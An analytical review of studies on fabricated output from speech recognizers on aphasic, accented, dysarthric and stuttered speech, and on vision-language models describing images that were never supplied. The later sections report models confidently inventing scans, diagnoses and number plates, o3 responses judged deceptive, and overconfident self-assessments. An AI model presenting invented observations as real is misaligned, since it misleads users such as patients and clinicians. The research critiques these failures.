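In the 2023 data behind *Careless Whisper*, transcripts of people with aphasia had nearly twice as many fabrications per word as those of people without it, but about 30% fewer per hour. The two rates differ because people with aphasia took longer to say fewer words. For someone dictating a message, the rate per word matters more, because the message has the same number of words however slowly they speak. A clinic that records half-hour appointments would care more about the rate per hour.

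The way the team split the recordings into segments may explain the lower hourly rate for aphasic speech. Whisper tended to add fabricated text after the real words, so more segment endings meant more places where fabrication could occur. An hour of control speech contained about 460 endings, compared with about 230 for aphasic speech. In the later audit, control speech had about 50 endings per hour and aphasic speech about 90, and people with aphasia fared worse on every measure.

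The larger gap in the later audit does not cleanly confirm the earlier one. Mei and colleagues reviewed only 1,198 segments by hand, chosen because their transcripts had extreme scores on measures such as character error rate. One invented sentence affects the score of a 27-word transcript much more than that of a 100-word one, so the search was more likely to miss fabrications in the control group, whose transcripts were longer. Also, 35 of the 56 cases involved text in other languages, which the team had excluded from its earlier count.

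### How much pauses explain

Koenecke and colleagues suspected that long pauses caused the extra fabrications. A voice activity detector, which marks the parts of a recording that contain speech, found no voice in 41% of the average segment from speakers with aphasia, compared with 15% for control speakers. Later papers have cited this link, including one by Zolkepli, who reports it as showing that Whisper's failures affect some speakers more than others.

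Within each group, though, segments with fabrications had only slightly more silence than the rest. The averages were 42.4% and 40.6% for people with aphasia, and 16.2% and 15.4% for the control group. For both groups combined, they were 29% and 26%. Most of that combined gap exists because people with aphasia, who pause more, account for a larger share of the segments with fabrications than of the rest.

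The team also used logistic regression, which estimates how each characteristic changes the odds of a fabrication when the others stay the same. A coefficient β multiplies the odds by exp(β × the size of the change). Three of the results, applied to the average differences between the groups, are:

- pauses, from 15% to 41% of the segment: exp(0.951 × 0.26) ≈ 1.28
- four more words in the segment: exp(0.056 × 4) ≈ 1.25
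- having aphasia: exp(0.368) ≈ 1.44

People with aphasia paused more, which raised the odds of fabrication, but they also said about four fewer words per segment, which lowered the odds by almost as much. After adjustment, the multiplier for aphasia itself is 1.44, about the same as the 1.42 from the raw counts. Pauses therefore explain at most part of the gap. The evidence for a separate effect of aphasia is weaker than the evidence for pauses (p ≈ 0.07, compared with 0.03). In six other versions of the analysis, the multiplier for aphasia ranged from 1.3 to 3.3 and was statistically significant in five.

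In a further comparison, the team matched 2,352 segments on speaking speed and share of silence as well as on the speakers' characteristics, and people with aphasia still had significantly more fabrications. The paper gives the rates as 0.02% and 0.006%, but these must be proportions (about 2% and 0.6%), because 0.02% of 2,352 segments is less than one segment. The result is based on only about 30 fabrications.

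Pauses may matter less than expected because Whisper pads each segment to 30 seconds, which left about 21 seconds without speech in the average aphasic segment and about 23 in the average control segment. However, natural pauses contain breathing and room noise, unlike padding.

Mei and colleagues again found that both pauses and aphasia raised the odds of fabrication. The groups' average shares of silence were closer this time, at 30% for speakers with aphasia and 18% for the control group, and that difference multiplies the odds by about 1.3. Having aphasia multiplied them by about 4.5. Compared with the control group, fluent aphasia multiplied the odds by 5.6 and non-fluent aphasia by 7.0, so even people with aphasia who speak without much hesitation appeared to be at higher risk. All these multipliers are very uncertain because the control group had only three fabrications.

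In February 2024, the team altered 241 recordings in seven ways and ran them through Whisper again. They found 150 fabrications in the 1,928 transcripts of the original and altered versions. White noise throughout the recording significantly increased the number of fabrications, as did loud everyday noise, which made some of the speech inaudible even to people. Cutting off the recording mid-sentence also increased the number, and Whisper then tended to add a word or two that seemed to be a prediction of what came next. Ten seconds of silence at the start did not increase the number significantly.

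That last result suggests another reason for the gap. People with aphasia often leave sentences unfinished, and a decoder that has learned how sentences usually continue may finish them. In the 2023 tests, one speaker trailed off after "the cars, some", and Whisper continued with "some men are homeless". Neither paper tests this explanation directly. In the experiment, Whisper fabricated text more often for people with aphasia, in 85 cases compared with 65 for the other group, but the groups did not differ significantly under any of the alterations.

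### Other recognizers and later versions

Koenecke and colleagues also ran the 187 segments on which Whisper had fabricated text through services from Google, Amazon, Microsoft, AssemblyAI and Rev AI. They found no comparable fabrications and concluded that the problem was specific to OpenAI at the time. But because they chose the segments for Whisper's failures, they would have missed any fabrications the other services make on different segments.

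Mei and colleagues also found no fabrications when the same five companies' services transcribed their wider set of recordings. For these services, they only spot-checked transcripts with warning signs like those in Whisper's output, so they could have missed other kinds of fabrication.

A test on a different kind of speech somewhat supports the conclusion that Whisper was unusual. *Transcription Accuracy of Automatic Speech Recognition for Orthodontic Clinical Records* reports fabrications in 57 of 200 transcripts from Whisper large-v2. None of the nine other tools or configurations had more than one, and GPT-4o Transcribe, a later OpenAI model, had none.

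All six services in the later AphasiaBank audit had word error rates 6 to 10 percentage points higher for people with aphasia, but the researchers found invented sentences in the output of only one recognizer.

Whisper improved during 2023. When Koenecke and colleagues reran the 187 segments in December, it still fabricated text in only 12. Chance alone cannot explain such a large drop, because about 80% of the segments that failed in one spring run had also failed in the other. The team credits updates to Whisper in late November. Nine of the remaining 12 segments came from people with aphasia, but that is too few to show that the updates helped them less.

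The team also reran a sample of 250 segments from the full collection and found one new fabrication. The speaker, who has aphasia, had said little more than two names, and Whisper added a question about friends going to see "Dorothy Maxwell". One case in 250 is compatible with a true rate from almost zero to about 2.2%, so this sample cannot show whether the overall rate fell below the earlier 1.4%.

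Zolkepli points out that developers have trained newer recognizers, such as Distil-Whisper, on transcripts from old versions of Whisper. If those transcripts contain fabrications, the new models could learn to make the same mistakes. No independent group appears to have repeated the AphasiaBank count, and there seems to be no published count for the recognizers that OpenAI and its competitors sell now.

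### Studies that measure only errors

Most other recent work on aphasic speech reports error rates. *Benchmarking Automatic Speech Recognition for Aphasia* (Kollapally and Akers, 2025) compared four recognizers after training them further on recordings from another part of AphasiaBank. Whisper had the lowest median word error rate, at about 21%, and all four produced too few verbs relative to nouns. Losing verbs can remove the point of a sentence, but it is an error of omission rather than fabrication. The study tested only 21 minutes of recordings, had no control group and did not count fabrications. *Task-Dependent Linguistic Measures in Aphasia Discourse* (2026) cites this benchmark as evidence that automatic transcription of aphasic speech is "not yet straightforward".

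Users also differ in what they consider an error. Mei and colleagues asked six people with aphasia how they would like a recognizer to transcribe a hesitant sentence. All six chose the version without fillers, fragments or repetitions, because it was closest to what they had meant. Some also saw a use for a more literal transcript in speech therapy, as a record of their progress. Everyone in the survey was concerned about fabrications, which add words rather than just removing them.

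In therapy, a recognizer that replaces a patient's word with a likelier one can make the assessment inaccurate. In *Application of Whisper in Clinical Practice*, Davudova, Gruia and colleagues (2025) tested Whisper on recordings of stroke patients and healthy people naming pictures, usually with a single word. The small version had a word error rate of 100.5% for patients and 96.5% for healthy speakers. These rates do not separate invented words from misheard ones. Since Whisper did almost as badly on healthy speech, most of the difficulty must come from the isolated words rather than the patients' impairments.

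Further training on the same task cut the best error rates to 26.4% for patients and 8.8% for healthy speakers, but it also led models to sometimes replace what a patient said with the expected word. The test has only 30 pictures, so training on it gives a model a strong bias toward the expected words. When one patient said "comg", a trained model wrote "comb". Such errors were rare. The models with the best results on patients wrote the expected word in two of the 88 test recordings where the patient had not said it, compared with none or one before the training. But the test is meant to show whether a patient can produce the word, and a therapist who read "comb" in the transcript would mark the answer as correct.

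## Accented, dysarthric and stuttered speech

Dysarthria is slurred, slow or imprecise speech that occurs when a neurological condition, such as cerebral palsy or Parkinson's disease, weakens control of the speech muscles. Aphasia, in contrast, affects language more than pronunciation. People who stutter repeat sounds, stretch them or get stuck before them. Recordings of these speakers, and of people with unfamiliar accents, contain plenty of speech, but it differs from most of the speech in the training data. A recognizer could transcribe more words incorrectly, leave words out or add text that nobody said, and most studies do not distinguish between these failures.

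The words in accented, dysarthric or stuttered speech are often recoverable. Strangers struggle to understand Paulo Condado, a researcher with cerebral palsy, but his family and his colleague Fernando Lobo understand him almost perfectly. In *DIY Customized Speech Recognition for a Person with Speech Disabilities* (Condado and Lobo, 2026), Whisper large-v3 had a word error rate of 30% on 100 of Condado's sentences. Further training on a few hundred recordings of his voice reduced the rate to 12%, so the audio must have contained information that the original model could not use.

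### Error rates on unfamiliar recordings

*Lost in Transcription, Found in Distribution Shift* directly tests the link between unfamiliar recordings and fabrication. The researchers ran about 20 speech recognizers on samples of up to 1,000 recordings from audiobooks, accented English, medical consultations, meetings, court hearings, air traffic control and other sources. None of the test sets focuses on speech disabilities.

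A language model, GPT-4o mini, compared each transcript with the correct text and labelled it as a hallucination, another kind of error or correct. The hallucination error rate (HER) is the number of transcripts labelled as hallucinations divided by the number of recordings. To measure how unusual a test set is, the researchers compared a network's internal representations of two sets of recordings:

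D = (1/L) Σₗ ‖E[hₗˢ] − E[hₗᵗ]‖²

Here hₗ is the representation at layer l of L, E is the average over recordings, s is the familiar set and t is the test set. The familiar set was LibriSpeech, a collection of audiobook recordings that most recognizers handle well. D therefore measures distance from clean audiobooks, which only roughly approximates distance from the varied recordings Whisper was trained on.

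Both error rates rose almost linearly with the distance D, with a correlation of 0.91 for HER and slightly lower for word error rate. The table gives both rates for Whisper and Meta's SeamlessM4T, which predict text from their own earlier output, and for Wav2Vec2, which does not.

| Test set (WER / HER, %) | Whisper large-v3 | SeamlessM4T large | Wav2Vec2 large |
|---|---|---|---|
| LibriSpeech, audiobooks | 2.2 / 0.3 | 3.4 / 0.5 | 6.5 / 0.0 |
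| GLOBE, accented English | 3.4 / 2.5 | 19.2 / 21.4 | 27.0 / 10.3 |
| PriMock57, medical consultations | 19.2 / 4.5 | 44.5 / 27.4 | 47.9 / 13.7 |
| AMI, meetings | 23.4 / 10.1 | 63.7 / 46.2 | 53.0 / 22.7 |

The labels are not reliable enough to treat HER as a count of fabrications. GPT-4o mini had no access to the audio, and the definition it applied includes serious changes of meaning, which can result from mishearing. To check the labels, the researchers had people classify 500 transcripts, all with word error rates above 60%. Two people agreed on 71% of them, and GPT-4o mini agreed with a person on 60%. Hardly any transcript with that many errors could count as correct, so only two labels were plausible, and choosing between them at random would produce agreement about half the time. GPT-4o mini agreed more often with another language model, Gemini 2.0 Flash (78%), than with people.

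The trend is still informative because errors other than small misspellings become more common on unfamiliar recordings. But the test sets differ in vocabulary, microphones and background noise as well as in how people speak. In a smaller experiment that altered the recordings themselves, changing the pitch or speed of the speech raised both error rates by about 242% for Whisper and SeamlessM4T, while adding white noise raised them by about 142%. An unusual voice can therefore raise error rates as much as noise does, although the comparison depends on how strongly the researchers applied each change.

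### Accents and dialects

Whisper large-v3 made only slightly more word errors on the accented English in GLOBE than on audiobooks, but its HER was about eight times as high. This is some evidence that accents lead to fabrication as well as mishearing, though the same doubts about the labels apply.

Ginjala and colleagues ran nine speech recognizers on 511 recordings of Indian-accented English and counted the inserted words. Whisper large-v3 inserted 495 words, or 9.6% of the number spoken, compared with about 1% for American accents. The smaller Whisper medium inserted 79 on the same recordings, and the five recognizers that use large language models as decoders each inserted between 35 and 158. The team concludes that Whisper large-v3 hallucinates selectively on Indian accents.

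However, a single recording could explain most of this excess. One quoted transcript is a loop of "the 1st day of the 1st day of", and the settings allowed up to 440 tokens per transcript. Such a loop would produce mostly repetitions and function words such as "the" and "of", which made up about 90% of the inserted words. Whisper large-v3 inserted no more content words than Whisper medium (46 compared with 49).

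The team repeatedly resampled the recordings to estimate a 95% confidence interval for Whisper's word error rate, which runs from 9.5% to 43.5%. The lower end is almost exactly the error rate without insertions, as would happen if some resamples left out a single transcript with a very large number of inserted words. The team had also turned off random sampling, which disabled the retry that Whisper's standard software makes when text looks repetitive. The result shows that Whisper can fail badly on Indian-accented speech, but not that it often does.

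Some inserted content words also look like a mixture of mishearing and guessing. Whisper transcribed one speaker's "grow sea monkeys" as "go and see what happens". "Go and see" sounds similar to "grow sea", and "what happens" is a likely continuation.

Most other work on accents reports only word error rates, which cannot show whether a recognizer fabricates more for some speakers. *Towards Fair ASR For Second Language Speakers Using Fairness Prompted Finetuning* (Swain, Maji and colleagues, 2025) found that these rates varied widely across 26 groups of second-language speakers for both Whisper and SeamlessM4T.

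*Automatic Speech Recognition for Non-Native English* (2025) documents invented phrases, but a written prompt seems to have triggered them. The researchers gave Whisper a prompt meant to make it keep fillers such as "uh". One transcript then included "and they are not going to pick the right suitcase", which the speaker had not said and which did not appear when Whisper ran without the prompt.

*Does Whisper understand Swiss German?* (2024) also found invented sentences, in four of 16 transcripts of whole conversations. In one, a woman was describing her mother's death, and Whisper added a sentence meaning "My wife, whom I loved so much." Another ended with a subtitle credit, the kind of stock phrase Whisper writes over silence. The researchers saw no pattern in when this happened and did not think it was specific to Swiss German. There was no comparison with standard German, so the count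 is not evidence that the dialect made fabrication more likely. Whole conversations also give a model many more chances to invent something than the single sentences in the aphasia study by Koenecke and colleagues.

There seems to be no larger count of fabrications for languages with little training data. *Stuttering-Aware Automatic Speech Recognition for Indonesian Language* (2026), for example, reports word and character error rates on artificial stuttering.

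### Dysarthric speech

*Benchmarking Commercial Speech Recognition and Multimodal Large Language Models on Dysarthric Speech* (Alsayegh and Masood, 2026) tested eight commercial services in September 2025. Four were conventional speech recognizers (AssemblyAI, Whisper large-v3 and two versions of Deepgram's Nova-3), and four were general models that accept audio (GPT-4o, GPT-4o Mini, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Flash). The 732 recordings came from eight people with cerebral palsy or amyotrophic lateral sclerosis, a disease that destroys the nerve cells controlling movement.

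| Severity | Speakers | Recordings | Lowest word error rate | Highest word error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mild | 2 | 195 | 0.9% (GPT-4o) | 7.6% (Gemini 2.5 Flash) |
| Moderate | 2 | 253 | 17.7% (Whisper) | 31.6% (Gemini 2.5 Flash) |
| Severe | 4 | 284 | 51.8% (AssemblyAI) | 68.8% (Gemini 2.5 Flash) |

The general models have much stronger expectations about language, but they did no better than conventional recognizers on severe dysarthria.

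The benchmark does not separate fabrication from other errors. For every service, most errors on severe speech were substituted words, but a substitute can be close to the spoken word or unrelated to the audio. Alsayegh and Masood also capped the error rate of each recording at 100%, which hides how much extra text a model wrote. In one case, Gemini 2.5 Flash produced about 4,019 words for an eight-word sentence.

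They did count transcripts in the wrong language. GPT-4o wrote these for 38 of the 284 severe recordings (13%) and GPT-4o Mini for 54 (19%), but the Gemini models almost never did. Not all of these transcripts were pure invention. For "Usually minus several buttons", GPT-4o wrote "Lygau mae sawl bacyns", which looks like Welsh. "Sawl" is Welsh for "several", so the transcript evidently kept some of the meaning.

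A prompt asking for a word-for-word English transcript cut the wrong-language outputs to at most 11 per model. On severely impaired speech, GPT-4o's word error rate fell from 60.1% to 52.9%, and GPT-4o Mini's from 66.0% to about 55%. One version of the prompt also told the models not to guess at unclear words, but removing that sentence changed the OpenAI models' error rates by about 0.3 percentage points. The prompts did not consistently help the Gemini models and sometimes made them worse. The prompts seem to have helped the OpenAI models mainly by specifying the output language, and had no clear effect on guessing.

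A larger study, *When Audio-Language Models Fail to Leverage Multimodal Context for Dysarthric Speech Recognition* (Moure, Pokel and colleagues, 2026), used 11,218 recordings of dysarthric speech and defined hallucination as a word error rate above 100%. Across ten models, the hallucination rate ranged from 2.6% for Voxtral-Small, an open model from Mistral, to 27.9% for Audio Flamingo 3. But Audio Flamingo 3 had often described the audio instead of transcribing it, and clearer instructions cut its rate to 2.9%.

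This definition identifies long-winded output better than it identifies fabrication. In the distribution-shift study, Whisper transcribed "ripped ocean jumper" as "Thank you." This is clearly a fabrication, but it would not count because its word error rate is exactly 100%, and the definition requires a higher rate. A refusal would count if it was longer than the sentence spoken. Gemma-4-12B, for example, treated some recorded voice commands as instructions to itself and declined to carry them out.

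Moure and colleagues also gave the models a description of the speaker's diagnosis and speech. Voxtral-Small's hallucination rate rose to 8.3%, and some models wrote repetitive loops that imitated the speech problems in the description. Random text of the same length raised word error rates almost as much, so irrelevant text in the prompt alone seems to make a model rely less on the audio.

Both dysarthria studies show that models produce badly unfaithful text from dysarthric speech. Neither includes a comparison group without dysarthria, so they don't show how much more often this happens than with typical speech.

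No one appears to have counted fabrications for deaf speakers. *Toward Fair Speech Technologies* (Lin, Tsai and colleagues, 2026) reviewed more than 400 studies of fairness in speech technology. Its search terms included disability, dysarthria and children's speech, but not deafness.

### Stuttered speech

Stuttering raises error rates even for strong recognizers. *Lost in Transcription* (2024), which is separate from the distribution-shift study, found that adding artificial stuttering to audiobook recordings raised Whisper's word error rate from 3.1% to 19.8%. *J-j-j-just Stutter* (Sridhar and Wu, 2025) found that Whisper did especially badly when podcast speakers repeated individual sounds. A likely reason, given in *STEAMROLLER* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2026), is that recognizers mistake repeated syllables for separate words. That would be a recognition error rather than a fabrication,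 because the extra words come from sounds the speaker made.

Error rates for stuttered speech also depend on what counts as the correct transcript. Suppose someone says "I I want to uhmm go". A literal transcript keeps the repetition and the filler, while an intended transcript reads "I want to go". If researchers score against the intended transcript, they will count a faithfully transcribed repetition as an inserted word, which could look like fabrication.

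Toyin, Umesh and Aldarmaki (2026), in *What Counts as an Error?*, scored 11 recognizers against both literal and intended transcripts of 3,430 interview clips. Canary-1B-v2, an NVIDIA model that uses its earlier output to predict the next text, had the lowest word error rate on intended transcripts, at 13.9%, but its rate on literal ones was 22.0%. Another NVIDIA model, which does not use its earlier output, had the lowest rate on literal transcripts, at 17.2%, but its rate on intended ones was 27.4%. NVIDIA trained the two largely on the same kind of data, so their designs probably explain much of the difference.

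### Which failures a reader can notice

The second NVIDIA model uses connectionist temporal classification (CTC), as does Wav2Vec2. A CTC recognizer assigns a piece of text, such as a letter, or a blank to each short slice of audio, then merges repeats and removes the blanks. For audio x and a sequence of such labels π, the probability is

P(π | x) = Πₜ P(πₜ | x)

Each factor depends on the audio but not on the other labels, so if the model is unsure of a sound, the text so far doesn't steer it towards a real word or a sensible sentence. Canary and Whisper do use the text so far, which helps them remove repetitions but can also lead them to a fluent wrong answer.

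| What the person said | Recognizer | Transcript |
|---|---|---|
| "i had the th the th th therapy" | NVIDIA CTC | "i had the ta the ta they they a rapi" |
| The same recording | Canary | "I had the tape, the tape, the repeat." |
| "to callier center" | Canary | "to calgary center" |
| "The misguided souls have lost their way" | GPT-4o | "The soldiers have lost." |

A reader will see that "a rapi" is wrong and may work out "therapy", but can't tell from "calgary" that the speaker named somewhere else. Most of these examples are misreadings or rewriting rather than fabrication, because traces of the original sounds remain. The fluent ones are still as hard to detect as invented text.

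Recognizers with text-predicting decoders can also leave words out. In *Beyond Word Error Rate* (2026), 107 people read the same passage aloud and in a whisper. The recognizer Whisper had a word error rate of 1.5% on normal speech and 11.5% on whispered speech. Missing words accounted for 10.4 percentage points of the whispered error rate and extra words for 0.3, so unfamiliar speech does not always lead a model to invent text. But whispering is also quieter than normal speech, and that may matter more than its being unusual. *WhisperD* (2025) likewise found that Whisper returned nothing for some people with dementia who spoke softly, but hallucinated when it failed to recognize their speech.

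A missing phrase is often harder to notice than an empty transcript. "The soldiers have lost" is a complete sentence, so a reader who did not hear the recording has no reason to suspect that the speaker said more.

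## Questions about images that were never supplied

A question about a missing image is the visual counterpart of a silent recording. The image may be missing because an upload failed, the user forgot to attach it, or one program in a chain dropped it before passing the question on. The model should say that the image is missing, but *Mirage* (Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues, 2026) found that leading vision-language models usually describe it anyway.

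### The Phantom-0 test

The team wrote 200 questions in 20 categories, from chest X-rays to number plates, and called the set Phantom-0. A typical question is "What type of fracture is visible in this chest X-ray?" They sent each question to the models through developer interfaces, with no image and no other instructions. GPT-5 then judged whether each response mentioned the missing image or expressed any uncertainty. The "mirage rate" is the share of responses that did neither.

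The models tested, which included GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, answered confidently more than 60% of the time on average. Adding an instruction to rely on "the visual evidence in the data", a common kind of line in evaluation prompts, raised the rate to between 90 and 100% for most models.

Many of the answers were very specific. Gemini 3 Pro gave a Texas number plate as BYR 3342 and the size of a crowd as exactly 98 people. When the models were asked to identify the tissue on a microscope slide, GPT-5 answered kidney and Claude Sonnet 4.5 answered heart muscle.

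The rate is a slightly loose measure, because a confident response counts as a mirage even if it describes nothing visual. GPT-5 also judged the responses while being one of the models tested.

Mirages were less common in the companies' own chat apps, which probably have extra safeguards. But when the team added "Number of attachments: 1" to the question, the apps produced mirages about as often as the developer interfaces did. Answering is less unreasonable in that case, because the added line falsely indicates that an image exists. The error is also realistic, since software can easily list an attachment that never arrived.

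### Why the invented scans show disease

In a second test, Asadi and colleagues asked Gemini 3 Pro to describe a medical image and give a final diagnosis. They did this 200 times for each of five kinds of image: a skin mole, an electrocardiogram (ECG), a brain MRI, a chest X-ray and a pathology slide. Only the random seed changed between runs. They told the model in the prompt that one image was attached, but they attached none.

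"Normal" and responses with no diagnosis were among the most frequent results, but diseases taken together were far more common. They included melanoma, other cancers and a type of heart attack that needs treatment within hours.

When a model is asked repeatedly about an image it was never given, its answers roughly reflect what such images contained in its training data. Ahmed and colleagues argue that training images tend to be noteworthy ones. Suppose one mole in a thousand is a melanoma, but one in three labelled photographs of moles shows a melanoma. A model trained on those photographs will diagnose melanoma in about a third of its runs when it is given no image. That rate may be reasonable for photographs in a dermatology collection, but it is far too high for the average person's moles.

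The prompt may also have contributed by asking for a "final diagnosis", which invites the name of a disease, and people rarely ask about a mole that doesn't worry them. Nobody seems to have compared the invented diagnoses with the contents of a training set, so how much each cause contributes is unknown. The skew is not universal. For example, GPT-5 reported no acute abnormality when it interpreted a missing chest X-ray in Phantom-0.

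### Benchmark scores without images

Four models answered questions about pictures from six standard benchmarks, both with and without the images. Without the images, they kept 70 to 80% of their accuracy on average, so a correct answer on these benchmarks does not necessarily show that the model used the picture.

The paper also gives counts of correct answers without images for three models on three of the benchmarks. The second percentage in each cell comes from those counts.

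| Accuracy with / without images | GPT-5.1 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Gemini 3 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| MicroVQA (microscopy) | 61.5% / 43.8% | 63.5% / 44.9% | 68.8% / 32.1% |
| MedXpertQA-MM (medicine) | 65.5% / 43.9% | 65.9% / 49.2% | 77.8% / 37.9% |
| MMMU-Pro (academic subjects) | 76.0% / 47.9% | 68.0% / 49.6% | 81.0% / 44.6% |

Without images, Gemini 3 Pro kept only about half of its accuracy on these benchmarks. Asadi and colleagues write that every model's score without images was larger than the increase from adding them, but the counts show that this is not true of Gemini 3 Pro on MicroVQA and MedXpertQA-MM.

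The share of accuracy that a model keeps without the images also includes lucky guesses. One of the six benchmarks consists of yes/no questions, where a model with 70% accuracy could keep 71% of it by guessing at random. On MicroVQA, which has five options per question, subtracting 20 points for random guessing from the scores with and without images lowers GPT-5.1's share from 71% to 57% and Gemini 3 Pro's from 47% to 25%. The text still helps both models, but less than the uncorrected shares suggest.

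The team also trained a small language model that cannot process images, a version of Qwen2.5 with 3 billion parameters. The training data was 100,000 questions and answers from ReXVQA, a large chest X-ray benchmark, without the X-rays. On the benchmark's held-out questions, the model beat all the leading multimodal models and scored over 10% higher than radiologists on average. It had an advantage because it had learned patterns in this question set, such as which kinds of option tend to be correct, but knowing them would not benefit any patient.

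A high score on such a benchmark is therefore weak evidence that a model reads images well. The team's remedy, B-Clean, removes every question that any of the compared models answered correctly without seeing the image. This left 23 to 26% of the questions on the three benchmarks in the table. GPT-5.1's accuracy with images fell from 61.5% on the full MicroVQA benchmark to 15.4% on the questions that remained.

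Neither figure reliably measures how much a benchmark depends on its images. If three models guessed independently among five options, at least one would be right on 49% of the questions, so B-Clean would discard nearly half of a benchmark even if every question required its image. The questions it keeps are also the ones that every model got wrong without the image. GPT-5.1's 15.4% is below the 20% expected from random guessing, perhaps because the model often repeated its wrong answer when it could see the image. If so, the prior outweighed the visual evidence, as in the soccer and volleyball captions that Fang and colleagues used.

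### Guessing and answering as if an image were there

If the model only relies on its expectations when it has no image, telling it that the image is missing should not change its accuracy. Asadi and colleagues tested this with GPT-5.1 on the three benchmarks in the table. In one condition, they asked the questions without images and did not mention the omission. In the other, they told the model that the image "has been removed" and asked for a best guess and a reason.

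Accuracy fell on all three benchmarks when sentences added to the prompt made clear that the model was guessing. When the prompt implied that an image was present, the model scored higher in 23 of MMMU-Pro's 30 subjects, lower in five and the same in two. The added sentences removed no information about the answers, so an ideal reasoner would have scored the same with or without them.

The team thinks the model operates in two ways. When it is asked to guess, it reasons cautiously from what the question openly states, but when it behaves as though an image were present, it also uses hidden patterns in how people write benchmark questions. If so, asking a model to guess, the usual way to find questions that need no image, misses many of them.

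More ordinary explanations are possible. The benchmarks are public, so a question in its usual form may help the model recall an answer from training, while an unusual instruction may interfere with that recall. In a separate test, Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy rose when the prompt included the benchmark's name, which fits both this explanation and the team's. The request for a reason may also have changed the answers. The comparison used one model and one wording, so it can't distinguish between these explanations.

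These explanations all add to the simple account of a prior. A decoder's probabilities depend on the whole prompt, including what it implies about the situation. "What does this X-ray show?" leads to the kind of text that follows an X-ray, while "the X-ray is missing" leads to the kind of text people write when they have to guess. The same model can therefore assign different probabilities to the same answer in the two cases, although it has no image in either. In the team's examples, GPT-5.1 openly reasoned from the question when the context made clear that the image was missing, and readers can judge such reasoning much more easily than an invented description.

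Rewards during training probably matter as well. A model rewarded only for correct answers gets no reward for pointing out that an image is missing. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports a test on questions about scientific charts with the charts removed. OpenAI classified 87% of the responses from o3, an earlier reasoning model, as deceptive, compared with 9% for the reasoning version of GPT-5, which OpenAI had rewarded during training for admitting when it could not do a task.

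The 9% figure is hard to reconcile with GPT-5's high mirage rate on Phantom-0. The two tests used different questions, settings and criteria, and OpenAI's training may also have worked best on situations similar to those it covered.

### Evidence from inside two open models

In *Mirage Probes*, Ben-Levi, Goldfeder and colleagues (2026) looked for signs of mirages in the internal activations of two open models, Ovis2.5-2B and Qwen3-32B-VL. They reworded each benchmark question four times and collected answers with and without the image. They labelled an answer given with the image as mirage-like if it matched the answer given without the image and used similar words, and as not mirage-like if the model admitted without the image that it could not answer. They then paired each mirage-like answer with one that was not mirage-like, given to a different wording of the same question about the same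 image.

A probe is a simple classifier that predicts such a label from a network's activations. On VQA-RAD, a set of radiology questions, the basic probe was right 75% of the time for Ovis and 72% for Qwen, where chance is 50%. A classifier given only the wording of the answers was right 62% and 59% of the time. But on MedXpertQA, the probe for Ovis was barely more accurate than the wording classifier, at 68% compared with 67%.

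A second kind of probe used the change in activations when the image was added, and reached 97% for Ovis and 96% for Qwen on VQA-RAD. This result is less impressive than it sounds because the label depends on how much the answer changed when the image was added, and the activations came from a pass over the whole conversation, including the answer.

A more basic weakness of the labels is that a model may give the same answer with and without an image because the question made the answer obvious and the image confirmed it. The probes can therefore detect that an answer resembles the one the model gives without an image, but not whether the model ignored the image.

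Ben-Levi and colleagues suggest that there are two kinds of mirage. In the first, which they call textual bias, the model answers from the words alone. In the second, the model forms a "spurious image", an internal representation of visual content that isn't there, and answers from that. To measure how much the words help, they compare the probability of the correct answer a* given the question Q with its probability given only "What is the answer?" (Q∅):

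PHI = log p(a* | Q) − log p(a* | Q∅)

For Ovis, the average was 1.20 on MMMU-Pro and 0.30 on MedXpertQA, so the questions made the correct answer more likely. On VQA-RAD it was −0.41, so the questions made it less likely. An automated rater judged that 98% of the mirage-like examples from VQA-RAD needed the picture, compared with 58% from MMMU-Pro and 50% from MedXpertQA. The words alone therefore don't seem to explain the mirages on VQA-RAD.

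This is indirect evidence for an internal image. The team found no mirage signal in the vision encoder or in the layers connecting it to the language model, so any spurious image would have to arise in the language model. Training probes only on questions that needed the image did not improve the probes. The team presents the distinction as a hypothesis and notes that nobody has yet tested it by altering the activations.

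### Models released in the second half of 2026

Newer models differ widely in how often they point out that an image is missing. In *Science Edge Evaluation*, Han, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave 28 models 1,116 questions about laboratory images and data, then repeated the questions without the images. The models withheld an answer and cited the missing image in 9.2% of cases. The table shows results for five of the models.

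| Model | Accuracy with images | Accuracy without images | Cited the missing image and gave no answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | 54.9% | 31.4% | 0.8% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 53.7% | 19.9% | 48.0% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 44.2% | 24.5% | 8.8% |
| Grok 4.7 | 37.0% | 12.8% | 51.2% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 30.6% | 20.9% | 3.0% |

OpenAI's models have improved on this measure, from 13.1% for GPT-5.5 to 48.5% for GPT-6.1 Sol. Google's have not: Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 1.3% and Gemini 4 Argon scored 0.8%. Claude Opus 5 never cited a missing image.

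The models did not necessarily fabricate the rest of the time. The prompt required the correct answer in a fixed format, and a guess counted as an answer even if the model warned that the image was missing. Safety filters also left some of the Claude models' responses empty.

A refusal counts as a wrong answer, so models get no credit for noticing that an image is missing. GPT-6 Astra therefore scores lower than Gemini 4 Argon without images, although it correctly answered 38% of the questions where it did not cite the missing image, compared with about 32% for Gemini. Across all 28 models, accuracy fell by only 14.5 percentage points when the images were removed, from about 35.5% to 21%, even though the benchmark's makers had tried to remove questions that could be answered from the text alone.

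Asking a model whether it has enough information is not a reliable safeguard. In *I Don't Miss You, but I Do*, Javadov, Schoess and von Wangenheim (2026) gave ten models, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5, only part of the input for a task. In one task, models had to identify a film's genres from either its poster or its plot summary. Each model said whether the input was sufficient and predicted what it would answer with both parts. The researchers then supplied both.

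On the film task, the median model changed its answer in 70.1% of cases, while median predictions of change were at most 9.6% on any of the four tasks. The prompt may have encouraged this overconfidence because it included a hint that repeating the current answer was normal if the missing part would add nothing. When Javadov and colleagues removed that hint for two of the models, the median predicted change on the film task rose from 10.3% to 32.0%, but it generally remained below the actual change.

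### Whether a mirage is a separate kind of error

Asadi and colleagues use "hallucination" for false details that a model adds to a real image or task, and "mirage" for cases where the image itself is imaginary. A mirage can even contain the right answer, as when a model answers a benchmark question correctly and justifies its answer by describing a scan it never received.

The distinction is useful, but mirages are still fabrication. The wording of the question may support the model's answer, but the model has no basis for describing a scan it was never given. Whisper likewise has no basis for thanking viewers when it transcribes silence, and that behavior can be explained without a separate theory of false frames.

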